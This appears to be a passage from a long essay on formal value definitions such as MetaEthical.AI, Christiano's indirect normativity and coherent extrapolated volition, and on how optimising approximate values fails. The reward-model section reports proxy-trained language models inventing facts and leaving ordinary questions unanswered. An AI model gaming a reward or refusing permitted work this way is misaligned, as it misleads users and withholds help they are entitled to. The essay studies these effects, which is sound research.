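One reader expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, such as the one that maps each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku invited readers to name one. The only uncomputable step Ku knew of was calculating Kolmogorov complexity, which some finite approximation could replace. Ku wrote that the rest should be computable, though its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

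The definition as written considers every way to translate brain states into states of a decision algorithm. A model of 20 neurons, each either on or off, has 1,048,576 states. If the algorithm has just two states, there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible translations, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A cleverer search might skip most of the candidate translations.

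| Part of the definition | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Causal models of the world and of every adult brain | No one has them |
| Measuring how well a candidate compresses a brain's transitions | Uncomputable if the measure is Kolmogorov complexity |
| Searching all candidates and translations | Infeasible, though computable for a finite model |
| Simulating all continuations of a person | Infeasible, though computable if their number and length are finite |
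| Combining everyone's utility functions | Infeasible for a realistic number of outcomes, and Ku expected to revise the rule |

Ku's claim that only one step is uncomputable depends on the models being finite. If continuations could last for any length of time, no program could finish simulating them all.

If Ku is right about the other steps, the whole definition is probably limit computable. Kolmogorov complexity is a whole number and its estimates only fall, so each estimate eventually stops changing. Suppose there are finitely many candidates for each brain, and the program can calculate the rest of each candidate's score exactly. If the program always uses the candidate with the best current score, with a fixed rule for ties, it will eventually settle on the right one, though no one can tell when it has. Exact ties can keep an approximation of AIXI switching between actions forever,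 but they don't cause that problem here.

Replacing Kolmogorov complexity would remove this problem, but the program would not be much closer to running, because the searches would still be infeasible and the inputs would still be missing.

### What a computable complexity measure would change

The replacement could also change the answer. Suppose a woman resolves every January to stop gambling, and gambles anyway. One candidate algorithm describes her as wanting to gamble and making resolutions out of politeness. Another describes her as wanting to stop but having a strong habit that often prevails. The program compares them by adding the bits needed to describe each algorithm to the bits needed to describe the behaviour it fails to predict. Suppose the exact measure gives totals of 750 bits for the first and 740 for the second. If charity does not favour either one, the program selects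 the second because its total is lower, and so concludes that she wants to stop.

An ordinary compressor, used in place of the exact measure, may miss a pattern in her lapses that a short program could reproduce. If that adds 40 bits to the second total, the first candidate wins by 30 bits, and the program attributes the opposite goal to her even though nothing about her brain has changed.

A defender of Ku could point out that exact Kolmogorov complexity doesn't give a unique answer either, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. Two machines whose measures differ by more than ten bits could give different answers about this woman. The exact definition therefore already requires an arbitrary choice, which makes a computable substitute easier to defend. But it also means that people's values, as the program defines them, may partly reflect a choice of programming language.

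Some substitutes would also treat people unequally. Suppose the measure counts only programs that finish within a time limit. Habits take few steps to simulate, but careful deliberation may take many. If a person's reasoning exceeds the limit, the measure will treat the results of that reasoning as noise, and the program may attribute to the person a simpler goal that fits some habit. It would then represent impulsive people more accurately than reflective ones, and the error would carry over into the social compromise. Ku's preference for charitable interpretations could offset this, but someone would have to decide how much compression to give up for a more charitable interpretation.

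### Christiano's idealised deliberation

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) defines value without having to interpret brains. "Indirect normativity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying a process for finding the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. Christiano's process starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain, found by searching for a model that explains brain scans. The definition supposes that this person can use a computer with unlimited time and memory. The person can think for as long as they like, simulate companions or whole societies, and eventually give an answer. Christiano explains in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012) that the answer is a number, which the AI system tries to make as high as possible. The simulated people can study the AI's behaviour and set the number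 accordingly.

Whether this definition is uncomputable depends on the details. The idealised computer is an ordinary Turing machine, so a program could carry out any deliberation that finishes, given enough time. But the person might accidentally start a computation that never halts, and then there would be no answer. Christiano suggested a safety net for anything that takes less than, say, a million years, but he ultimately wanted the person to be able to run computations of any length, which rules out a fixed cutoff. One reader proposed giving the idealised computer an oracle for halting questions. This would prevent accidental endless loops, but no ordinary program could then carry out the deliberation in general. The search for a brain model is also uncomputable if it looks for the shortest program that fits the scans, though a time limit would make it computable.

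Christiano argues that an AI system could have well-founded beliefs about the answer without running the deliberation. For example, it could believe that torturing people would lower the number. There is some precedent for learning a program's output without running it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), compares a person's morality to the short description of a Turing machine that writes about 4.64 × 10^1439 ones before halting. No computer could run the machine step by step until it halts, but people worked out the number by finding a pattern in its behaviour. However, no method can find a useful pattern in every program.

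Another reader's objection to Christiano shows that having an exact value is not enough. The reader replaces the brain scans in the definition with their cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but infeasible to reverse. The new definition first searches all possible data for a match, then continues as before. If the hash is long enough to identify the scans uniquely, the two definitions have the same value. But an AI system with the scans might learn enough about the person to infer that they would condemn torture, while one with only the hash could learn nothing like this without reversing it.

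Christiano had suggested that an AI unable to reason about people in this way could borrow their models of one another, or ask them. The reader replied that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that nobody knows how to formalise "torture" to answer its questions. The hashed definition is also exactly as computable as the original but much less useful to a bounded agent, which undermines the idea that a more computable definition must offer better guidance.

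Other readers doubted that the deliberation would preserve the person's values. Someone shut in a box for years to answer a moral question might become resentful and answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could use the computer to create pleasant surroundings and a community, but agreed that their values might change in other ways. For example, someone who realised they existed only in a hypothetical might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter.

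Ku thinks this is a greater problem for Christiano, whose definition extrapolates the whole person, biases included. MetaEthical.AI is meant to extrapolate only the person's reasoning about values. Ku's program also simulates whole continuations, which makes the contrast less sharp, but it relies on weights to discount those that go wrong. It would give a spiteful answer little weight unless the person's own standards endorsed spite, while in Christiano's definition that answer would determine the result. We can establish this difference from the definitions without running either.

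### Coherent extrapolated volition

Such comparisons are much harder to make with coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as a goal for advanced AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It is roughly what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what an idealised version of us would want, repeat this for humanity as a whole, and find the desires that converge.

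This is a description in words, and each phrase could be formalised in many ways. What people would want if they knew more may depend on the order in which they learned it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* uses "want*" for what idealised people would want. The asterisk marks the term as needing its own account.

Coherent extrapolated volition is therefore not yet defined exactly enough to be either computable or uncomputable. Suppose a program simulated people's reflection step by step. If the goal were whatever most people wanted after a thousand simulated years, it would be computable but infeasible. If the goal included only those wishes that eventually stop changing, the program would have to determine whether there is a stage after which a wish never changes. This question is at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and no program's guesses converge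 on the right answer to every question of this form. So one reasonable reading of "converge" would make the definition less computable than Ku's appears to be.

The proposal has no formal definition, but an informal phrase such as "more the people we wished we were" may identify what matters better than an exact formula that leaves something out. Still, nobody can work out what the proposal implies in a difficult case without first deciding how to complete the definition.

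### What code can and cannot establish

Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, and regards the code as notation for a theory that could also be written in mathematical logic. A complete program must reduce every term, including "rational" and "value", to operations on its inputs. This is an achievement for a theory of ethics because it rules out explanations that implicitly rely on the concept they are supposed to explain.

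The evidence that the program does what Ku intended is weaker. When Ku discussed testing, about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests, generally the easier ones. The tests uncovered mostly minor bugs, and Ku expected the remaining bugs to be mostly minor too. But code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test, and a program can pass every test on small inputs and still fail on inputs the size of a human brain.

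Exactness also helps critics find hidden assumptions. One reader noticed that Ku's social welfare function only ranked outcomes from best to worst. A ranking doesn't determine whether to prefer a middle outcome to a 50/50 chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to define people's preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

The same reader pointed out that the social compromise depends on how the program divides the world into outcomes. For example, a simple points system might give each outcome one point from each person for every outcome that person ranks below it. If five people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A, then A wins with 10 points to B's 9. But if C is divided into two versions that everyone considers equally good, B wins with 16 points to A's 15, though nobody's preferences have changed. Ku replied that the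 first version of the program assumes that the division is given, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI's own model of the world. This assumption makes the dependence explicit but doesn't justify any particular division.

None of this shows that the utility function would be the right one. Christiano considered his own exact definition inadequate as a solution and claimed only that it didn't *obviously* lead to terrible consequences. *An argument against indirect normativity* mentions but doesn't explain a further objection that Christiano agreed was serious.

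The dispute about whether Ku's program is correct centres on the word "distortion". One critic asked how to distinguish a distortion of someone's values from the values themselves, since what is a bias in one person may be a taste in another, and much of what makes people unique lies in such departures from a norm. Ku answered that distortions are changes in value that don't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards, such as changes caused by noise or mere association. These standards can differ from person to person, so removing distortions need not make everyone alike. The criterion is clear, but applying it requires the right account of a person's standards, and that account depends on the choice of decision algorithm and therefore on the complexity measure.

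Another critic thought that people's deepest standards leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that competition for status may lead many people to want to keep their current views from changing. Ku replied that the program follows only the paths on which people reason correctly from their standards, and that it gives conscious desires little weight unless those standards endorse them. This reply assumes that the standards are rich enough to settle moral questions, which is what the critic doubted. Running the program would not resolve the disagreement, because it would return a utility function whether or not Ku's theory of ethics was true.

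Ku compares the code to a scaffold whose parts others could replace with different philosophical theories, and suggests checking whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. This check could expose some errors, but it would need its own account of what people mean by "ought". If that account came from the same method of interpreting brains, it could repeat the program's mistakes.

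## When choosing by approximate values goes well or badly

An agent that can't evaluate a value definition exactly can still estimate the value of each option and choose the one with the highest estimate. Ku expects a scaled-down version of MetaEthical.AI to rely on heuristics and approximations in this way, while keeping an accurate concept of what they approximate. But even if the estimates converge on the true values under the definition as the computation runs, the agent's choices may never improve. Whether they improve depends on how large the errors are, which options they affect, and whether the estimates are too high or too low.

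### From estimates to choices

Let V(i) be the true value of option i and V_k(i) its estimate after k steps of computation. Suppose the agent takes option c, which has the highest estimate, when it could have taken option b. Since V_k(c) is at least V_k(b), a little algebra gives

$$V(b)-V(c)\;\le\;\bigl(V_k(c)-V(c)\bigr)-\bigl(V_k(b)-V(b)\bigr)$$

The agent's loss is at most the error in c's estimate minus the error in b's. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the loss is at most 2ε. The loss can reach this bound. For example, with ε = 1, an option worth 10 and an option worth 8 can both have an estimate of 9, so the agent may choose the worse one and lose 2. An error that is the same for every option causes no loss, however large it is. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about scores that add a constant to the true reward.

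This guarantee needs a single ε that covers all the options, and convergence for each option separately doesn't provide one. Suppose the options are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with option 0 worth 1 and all the others worth 0. At stage k, the estimates for options 0 to k are exactly right, and every option beyond k has an estimate of 2. The estimate for option n is then correct from stage n onwards, so every estimate converges to the true value. But at every stage the options with the highest estimates are those beyond k, so the agent always picks one of them and gets 0 instead of 1, however long the computation runs.

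The agent fails because its estimates start too high and there is always another option whose estimate is still too high. Uncomputability doesn't cause the failure, since the true values in this example are easy to compute. Someone who assumed every plan was sound until they found its flaw, and always chose the most promising one, would fail for the same reason.

Estimates that only rise towards the truth prevent this failure, because they never overrate anything. If c is the choice at stage k, then for any other option b

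$$V(c)\;\ge\;V_k(c)\;\ge\;V_k(b)$$

and V_k(b) rises towards V(b). The true value of the choice is therefore at least its rating, and in the long run the choices come as close as we like to the best available value, even with infinitely many options. The agent also learns something useful at every stage, namely a minimum for what it will get. It doesn't learn how much better another option might be.

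More computation can lead the agent to a worse option, even though the minimum value guaranteed by its choice never falls. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 7, but the agent's estimates are 6 for A and 5 for B. The agent picks A. If B's estimate then rises to 6.5, the agent switches to B, which is worth 3 less, and stays with it until further computation raises A's estimate above B's.

With finitely many options, overestimates eventually stop mattering. Let g be the gap between the best value and the next best. Each estimate converges, so eventually every error stays below g/2, and from then on the agent always chooses a best option. It may keep switching between options tied for best, as an approximation of AIXI can, but this loses no value. There is no general way to compute when this stage has arrived. Suppose one option is worth 1/2 and another is worth 1 if a certain program halts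 and 0 if it doesn't. A computable rule that gave a safe stopping time for every such program would solve the halting problem.

Even with finitely many options, an agent may start choosing correctly far too late for it to matter. If we cut off the infinite example at option N, the agent loses 1 at every stage before N and then chooses correctly. If the options are all the plans that take 100 bits to write down, N is about 10³⁰. A bounded agent can therefore spend its whole existence making worthless choices.

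### Why subtracting a harm removes the protection

Some values naturally have rising estimates. One is the probability that a process eventually produces a particular good result, since a search can only find more ways for that to happen. Another is AIXI's expected reward, in the version that weights each reward by its probability, provided no reward is negative. But most things people care about have costs as well as benefits.

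Suppose an option's value is its benefit minus its harm, and a search gradually finds both. The estimates of benefit and harm can only rise, but their difference can rise or fall, because a harm counts as zero until the search finds it. The infinite example can arise in this way. Suppose option 0 has a benefit of 1 and no harm, while every other option i has a benefit of 2, which is obvious from the start, and a harm of 2, which the search finds at stage i. Every estimate of benefit or harm only rises and eventually reaches the true value, but the agent still always gets 0.

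An agent that maximises the difference between the benefits and harms it has found so far favours options whose harms take longest to find. Suppose one plan has a benefit of 5 and an obvious harm of 1, and another has a benefit of 6 and a harm of 100 that takes a million steps to discover. The agent prefers the second plan for the first million steps.

The guarantee survives subtracting a harm if a program can compute the harm exactly, as it can with a known price. It would also survive if the agent could start from the worst case and lower its estimate of the harm as it ruled out dangers. But while an agent can confirm that a plan leads to an accident by searching until it reaches the accident, the claim that the plan never does concerns every future step. If the agent could compute estimates that rise to the true harm and others that fall to it, the harm would be computable. So when the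 agent estimates harms by searching for them, subtracting them destroys the guarantee unless they are computable.

An agent that knows the largest possible harm can subtract it from the value of every uncertain plan. The results are lower bounds on the plans' true values, but they don't converge on those values. If harms can be as large as 100, no benefit exceeds 10, and the agent knows that doing nothing is harmless, it will always prefer doing nothing.

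Another apparent remedy is to add a constant to every reward so that none is negative. This restores the rising estimates but can change the agent's goal. Leike and Hutter note that the optimal policies stay the same if the environment's probabilities form a full measure, so that it is certain to continue. In an environment that may end, the constant becomes a bonus for every extra turn. For example, an agent might have to choose between ending at once, for a total of 0, and taking ten turns at −0.1 each, for a total of −1. Adding 1 to the reward for each turn changes the totals to 0 and 9, which reverses the agent's choice.

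### Values that depend on the best explanation

Estimates can be even less stable when a definition, such as Ku's, takes a person's goals from the best explanation of their brain. Suppose a search for the shortest explanation finds A, at 1,000 bits, and later B, at 990 bits. The best length so far has fallen by 1% and will never rise. But if the person wants company according to A and solitude according to B, the estimated value of inviting guests might change from +1 to −1. An explanation of 985 bits could change it back. An agent that acts on the goals in the best explanation so far could therefore keep reversing its decisions, even as the search steadily finds shorter explanations.

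Averaging over explanations doesn't help much. If each explanation is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length, B has 1,024 times the weight of A. The average value of inviting guests is then +1 before the search finds B and about −0.998 afterward. Averaging moderates the estimate only when the search has found both explanations and their lengths are within a few bits of each other.

In *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, Adriaans and Vitányi study a similar instability in how well explanations fit data. A two-part code first describes a model and then identifies the data among the possibilities the model allows. They prove that a search for ever shorter codes can settle on a model with almost the best possible fit, but that there is no way to tell when it has. Until then, a shorter code can come with a model that fits the data less well.

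In one of their examples, the data are the first half, in dictionary order, of all n-bit strings with an even number of ones. With n = 20, a model that lists these strings in a branching diagram takes more than 19 million bits and fits perfectly. A simple model that allows every string with an even number of ones reduces the total to about 524,000 bits, nearly all of them used to specify which half occurred. But its fit is much worse, because it treats the data as a typical half when they are an extremely orderly one.

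This happens because the code for the first model is much longer than necessary. Adriaans and Vitányi show that switching to a shorter code is sure to improve the fit if it saves more than the excess length in the old model's description plus a small margin, but that excess is uncomputable. The example also concerns only fit. Two explanations of a person can fit equally well and still attribute opposite goals to them, so finding the best-fitting model wouldn't necessarily settle what the person values.

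### Whether simplicity can separate goals from faults

Opposite goals with nearly equal lengths are not a rare accident. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills and reasoning faults. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many pairs produce the same behaviour. For example, consider a woman who usually catches the 8:15 train but sometimes oversleeps:

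| Her planner | Her goal |
|---|---|
| Fairly competent, but prone to oversleep | To catch the train |
| The reverse, which pursues the opposite of any goal it is given | To miss the train |
| Takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward | To do, at each moment, exactly what she does |
| Follows a fixed routine whatever her goal is | None |

The first two pairs differ only by two minus signs. Let −p be the planner that responds to any goal as p would respond to its opposite. Then −p applied to −R produces p(R). In any language that can express this reversal briefly, the two pairs have nearly the same complexity. The last two pairs are also close to the simplest possible, because any pair determines the woman's behaviour and a short program can construct either of these two from the behaviour alone.

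Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Computing Kolmogorov complexity exactly can't help either. If the reversal takes 15 bits to express, then every 990-bit explanation has a counterpart of at most 1,005 bits that attributes the opposite goals to the person. Even with a perfect compressor, we would have no good reason to treat a 15-bit difference as evidence about what someone wants.

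The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as reversal have short code. A contrived language could give the right explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the last two in the table, because it has to specify many particular biases. The reversal result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

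They propose adding "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasoning well. People routinely agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong, so they must already share some such assumptions. The theorem is therefore an objection to using simplicity alone, and it leaves open whether modest additional assumptions would be enough.

Ku's program considers the causal structure of the brain and prefers charitable explanations, both of which the theorem leaves out. The brain's structure could count against the planner that considers only immediate rewards, since a brain that works out a route to the station does more than that. Structure alone can't rule out the reversed pair, because the same structure can be described with every desire relabelled as an aversion and the decision rule reversed. Charity, a normative assumption in Armstrong and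 Mindermann's sense, does rule it out, because it favours explanations in which the person's choices serve their goals. So Ku's approach has a plausible answer to the theorem, but the answer comes from charity and would be no weaker with a computable measure of complexity.

### What happens when systems optimise imperfect estimates

Researchers have measured the effects of optimising an imperfect estimate of value in experiments with reward models. A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict which response people will prefer from comparisons between pairs of responses. Developers use its scores to train a language model or to choose among several responses.

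Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the true value measurable by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, and then optimised against the proxies. To measure how far this moved a system from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the system's responses. Picking the best of n responses gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score followed

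$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

This rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score highly, gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

Some disappointment is inevitable when we select by noisy scores. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, an option that scores 4 above the mean has an expected true value only 2 above the mean. But this effect alone would never make the expected true value fall as the score rises, so other kinds of error must have caused the decline.

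Choosing by approximate values can go badly when errors are rare but enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly. If errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t, a system could increase the share of responses with errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This would raise its average score by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from its original behaviour would be less than 0.0002. It could raise its score without limit in this way while its responses remained, on average, no better than before. Developers commonly penalise this divergence to prevent over-optimisation, but the penalty would hardly prevent this.

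Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as we like. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. When they searched for sequences with extreme scores, using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only a few hundredths. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both value and error are light-tailed. They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which over-optimisation occurs.

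The amount of evidence behind an estimate also limits how much optimisation it can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true values of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a system learns from M comparisons and has a divergence of at most K, its average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

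where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this relationship accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to log M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M.

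Their proof also shows that if each estimate is the correct expected value given all the evidence, the chosen option's true value will on average equal its estimate, however hard the agent optimises. Over-optimisation can therefore happen only when the estimates depart from this standard.

Which options the errors favour can matter more than how large the errors are. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps against proxies for quality built on Qwen or Llama models. They measured true quality with the average of two larger reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in quality. Quality levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty on divergence.

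Neither proxy checked facts, but they led to opposite faults. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and models trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both proxies scored a response about the same whether or not it adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, so training did not make models more likely to adopt such suggestions. We would expect this from the inequality for choices, since errors affect an agent's choice only when they favour one option over another.

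Updating a proxy does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), repeated updates from an expert model brought a proxy that predicted only numerical scores back into line with the expert, but reinforcement learning over-optimised the updated proxy within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

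### From learned proxies to truncated definitions

All these experiments tested learned proxies. None tested a value definition whose computation is stopped early, where the errors have a different source. A learned proxy is wrong because it was trained on too little data or learned the wrong pattern from it, and searching through more responses doesn't correct it. When a computation is stopped early, the definition already determines the right answer, and the estimate can improve with more computation alone.

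This difference limits what we can conclude from the most pessimistic theory of proxies. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a highly capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will do worse than an agent acting at random, unless the goal contains a vast amount of information about what its designer values. The amount grows in inverse proportion to the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If that chance is at most one in a billion, the goal may have to contain billions of bits. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different clusters of outcomes, are independent, so that learning some reveals nothing about the rest. A definition short enough to write down connects the values of all outcomes through one formula, so an agent that has the definition has the information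 it needs but lacks the time to compute those values.

The effect of selection does carry over, because the inequality for choices holds whatever the source of the errors. An agent that searches a huge number of options with a truncated definition will therefore tend to find those it overrates. Extra computation helps if the agent uses it to evaluate the options it already has, but can do harm if the agent uses it to find new ones. In the infinite example, there are always more options that the agent has not examined. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation of a poor proxy can do better than none, and an agent with a truncated definition could likewise restrict its search to options that it has time to examine.

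Truncated definitions can also be safer than learned proxies in one respect. A definition whose estimates only rise toward the true value never overrates anything, whereas a reward model has no such guarantee. This advantage disappears if the definition subtracts harms that a search has yet to find. The danger then differs from the one Kwa and colleagues describe, in which heavy-tailed errors produce enormous scores that a cap would remove. A plan with a hidden harm can have an ordinary score, because the score includes only its benefits, and the loss from choosing it can be as large as the harm.

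In principle, an agent could use the results of an unfinished computation to estimate the value that the definition would assign to each plan, and rate the plan by that expected value. If those expectations were correct, choosing the highest-rated plan wouldn't bias its rating. But the agent would need accurate probabilities for harms it hasn't found, including harms that only a very long computation would reveal.

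Gao and colleagues could see where the true value peaked because their gold model scored every response. If the value's definition were uncomputable, or took longer than the age of the universe to evaluate, nobody could plot the true value to find its peak. Developers could still test a truncated definition on small cases where the full computation finishes, but stopping early does the least damage in those cases.

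## Whether being closer to an ideal is better

An agent's choices can get worse even as its estimates of value converge on the truth. Philosophers have debated the broader question of whether anyone who can't meet a standard of rationality gains by coming closer to it. They have mostly discussed coherence, which requires credences to obey the axioms of probability. Coherence is a good test case because we can measure how far credences are from it and prove what happens as that distance shrinks.

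No human being can be fully coherent, because full coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those nobody has recognised, and requires all of a person's credences, such as those about the next election and the economy, to fit together. Philosophers such as Richard Foley objected that this makes the standard irrelevant to people. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an unattainable standard can still matter if it lets us say which of two imperfect states is the better approximation. A machinist can't make a perfectly cylindrical part either, but the specification still determines which of two parts is better and gives the factory a reason to buy a better lathe. However, a rounder part is better because it works better in the machine, so a defender of coherence needs to show that more coherent credences also work better at something.

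### What moving towards coherence guarantees

Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have given the most precise answer. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that her train will be late and 0.6 that it won't. These add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1.

This exposes her to a sure loss. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. So she would pay $1.20 for two bets, one on each outcome. Exactly one of them would pay $1, so she would lose 20 cents whatever the train does. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

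Her credences are also less accurate than they need to be. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by taking the difference between each credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), squaring it, and adding up the results. Hers is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not the train is late. Both faults shrink as she moves her two credences towards 0.5:

| Credence in each outcome | Sure loss | Brier score, whatever happens |
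|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $0.20 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.500 |

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, proved that if a person with incoherent credences moves any part of the way in a straight line towards the closest coherent ones, her credences become less incoherent and more accurate however things turn out. The theorem covers measures of accuracy that are continuous, add up the scores for separate claims, are convex, and are strictly proper, which means that coherent people always expect their own credences to score best. The Brier score meets all these conditions. Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) adds that some path towards coherence both improves accuracy and reduces exposure to sure loss, though this guarantee doesn't cover every change that makes a person more coherent.

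A graph shows why the result holds for the Brier score. The horizontal axis is the credence that the train will be late, and the vertical axis is the credence that it won't. The coherent credences lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of this line are the two ways the truth could turn out. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings her closer to both ends. With more claims, the coherent credences form a region with flat sides and no dents, whose corners are the ways the truth could turn out. Moving from outside such a region to its nearest point brings her closer to every point in it, including the corners.

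The guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons between people, because coherence only requires that a person's credences fit together, and coherent credences can still be badly wrong. Suppose one man has coherent credences of 0.1 that the train will be late and 0.9 that it won't, while another has incoherent credences of 0.9 and 0.3. If the train is late, the coherent man's Brier score is 1.62 and the incoherent man's is 0.10. The incoherent man could still do slightly better by moving to 0.8 and 0.2, which would lower his score by 0.02 whether or not the train is late.

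In *Settling the Unsettled*, Jackson explains Staffel's position by contrasting two kinds of goods. Being the second choice for a dream job brings no benefit, but any progress in learning a language helps. Staffel argues that rationality is like learning a language. The theorem supports this for someone who moves along the right path, but Staffel doesn't claim that it tells people how to find that path. Her theory is meant for evaluating credences from the outside. Jackson found this somewhat disappointing in a book about imperfect thinkers, who might have hoped to use it in their own reasoning.

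### Comparing any two people

A further theorem shows that a person's degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that some alternative would guarantee, if we measure distance in the way that matches the measure of accuracy. Every comparison of incoherence is therefore a comparison of how much accuracy people could be sure of gaining. For example, the woman's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 from the nearest coherent ones. Moving there would improve her Brier score by exactly 0.02 in either case, and no other change would guarantee her more. The theorem doesn't require convexity, which is a controversial condition.

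When two people's credences lie on different paths, the less incoherent person can have the worse score. Someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 is passing up a sure improvement of 0.08, while someone with 0.4 and 0.7 is passing up only 0.005. But if the first claim is true, the more incoherent person has the better (lower) score, 0.40 against 0.85. The less incoherent person is better only in passing up a smaller sure improvement.

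Whether being less incoherent makes a person more rational is open to dispute. Suppose one gambler turns down an option certain to pay $90 more than the one she takes, and another turns down one certain to pay $1 more. The first seems to be the worse decision-maker, even if she happens to win more. This intuition supports treating incoherence as a real fault that comes in degrees. But incoherence is one fault among several, and being only slightly incoherent doesn't make up for ignoring the evidence.

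### Avoiding sure losses and making good choices

Konek (2022) argues in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that exposure to sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In his main example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them would remove a sure loss of 60 cents and improve his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands.

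It would also make some of his decisions worse. Suppose he must choose between these options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value, given the coin's real chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G looks better than F to anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3. If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly chooses G. If he raises that credence to 0.5, he chooses F and expects no Dutch book, but he gives up 0.8 on average. His original credence in tails was too low to support choosing G, and 0.5 is still too low.

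Joshua would do better to move towards 0.2 and 0.8, which match what he knows, than towards 0.5 and 0.5. Going halfway to 0.2 and 0.8 puts him at 0.2 and 0.5, with an expected Brier score of 0.41, while going halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a worse score of 0.545. Both moves halve his sure loss, so they score the same on the betting measure. Staffel could answer that moving straight to the nearest coherent credences was only a default for people with nothing else to go on, and Konek accepts this. But the example still counts against the measure, because credences of 0.2 and 0.794 are a much better guide to betting on this coin than 0.5 and 0.5, even though they expose Joshua to a sure loss of 0.6 cents and 0.5 and 0.5 expose him to none.

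Konek proposes to measure the practical value of a credence directly, as the average loss from acting on it instead of taking the option that turns out best. The average covers every possible decision between two options and gives more weight to decisions that the person is more likely to face or cares more about. Under weak assumptions, it is a strictly proper score, like the usual measures of accuracy.

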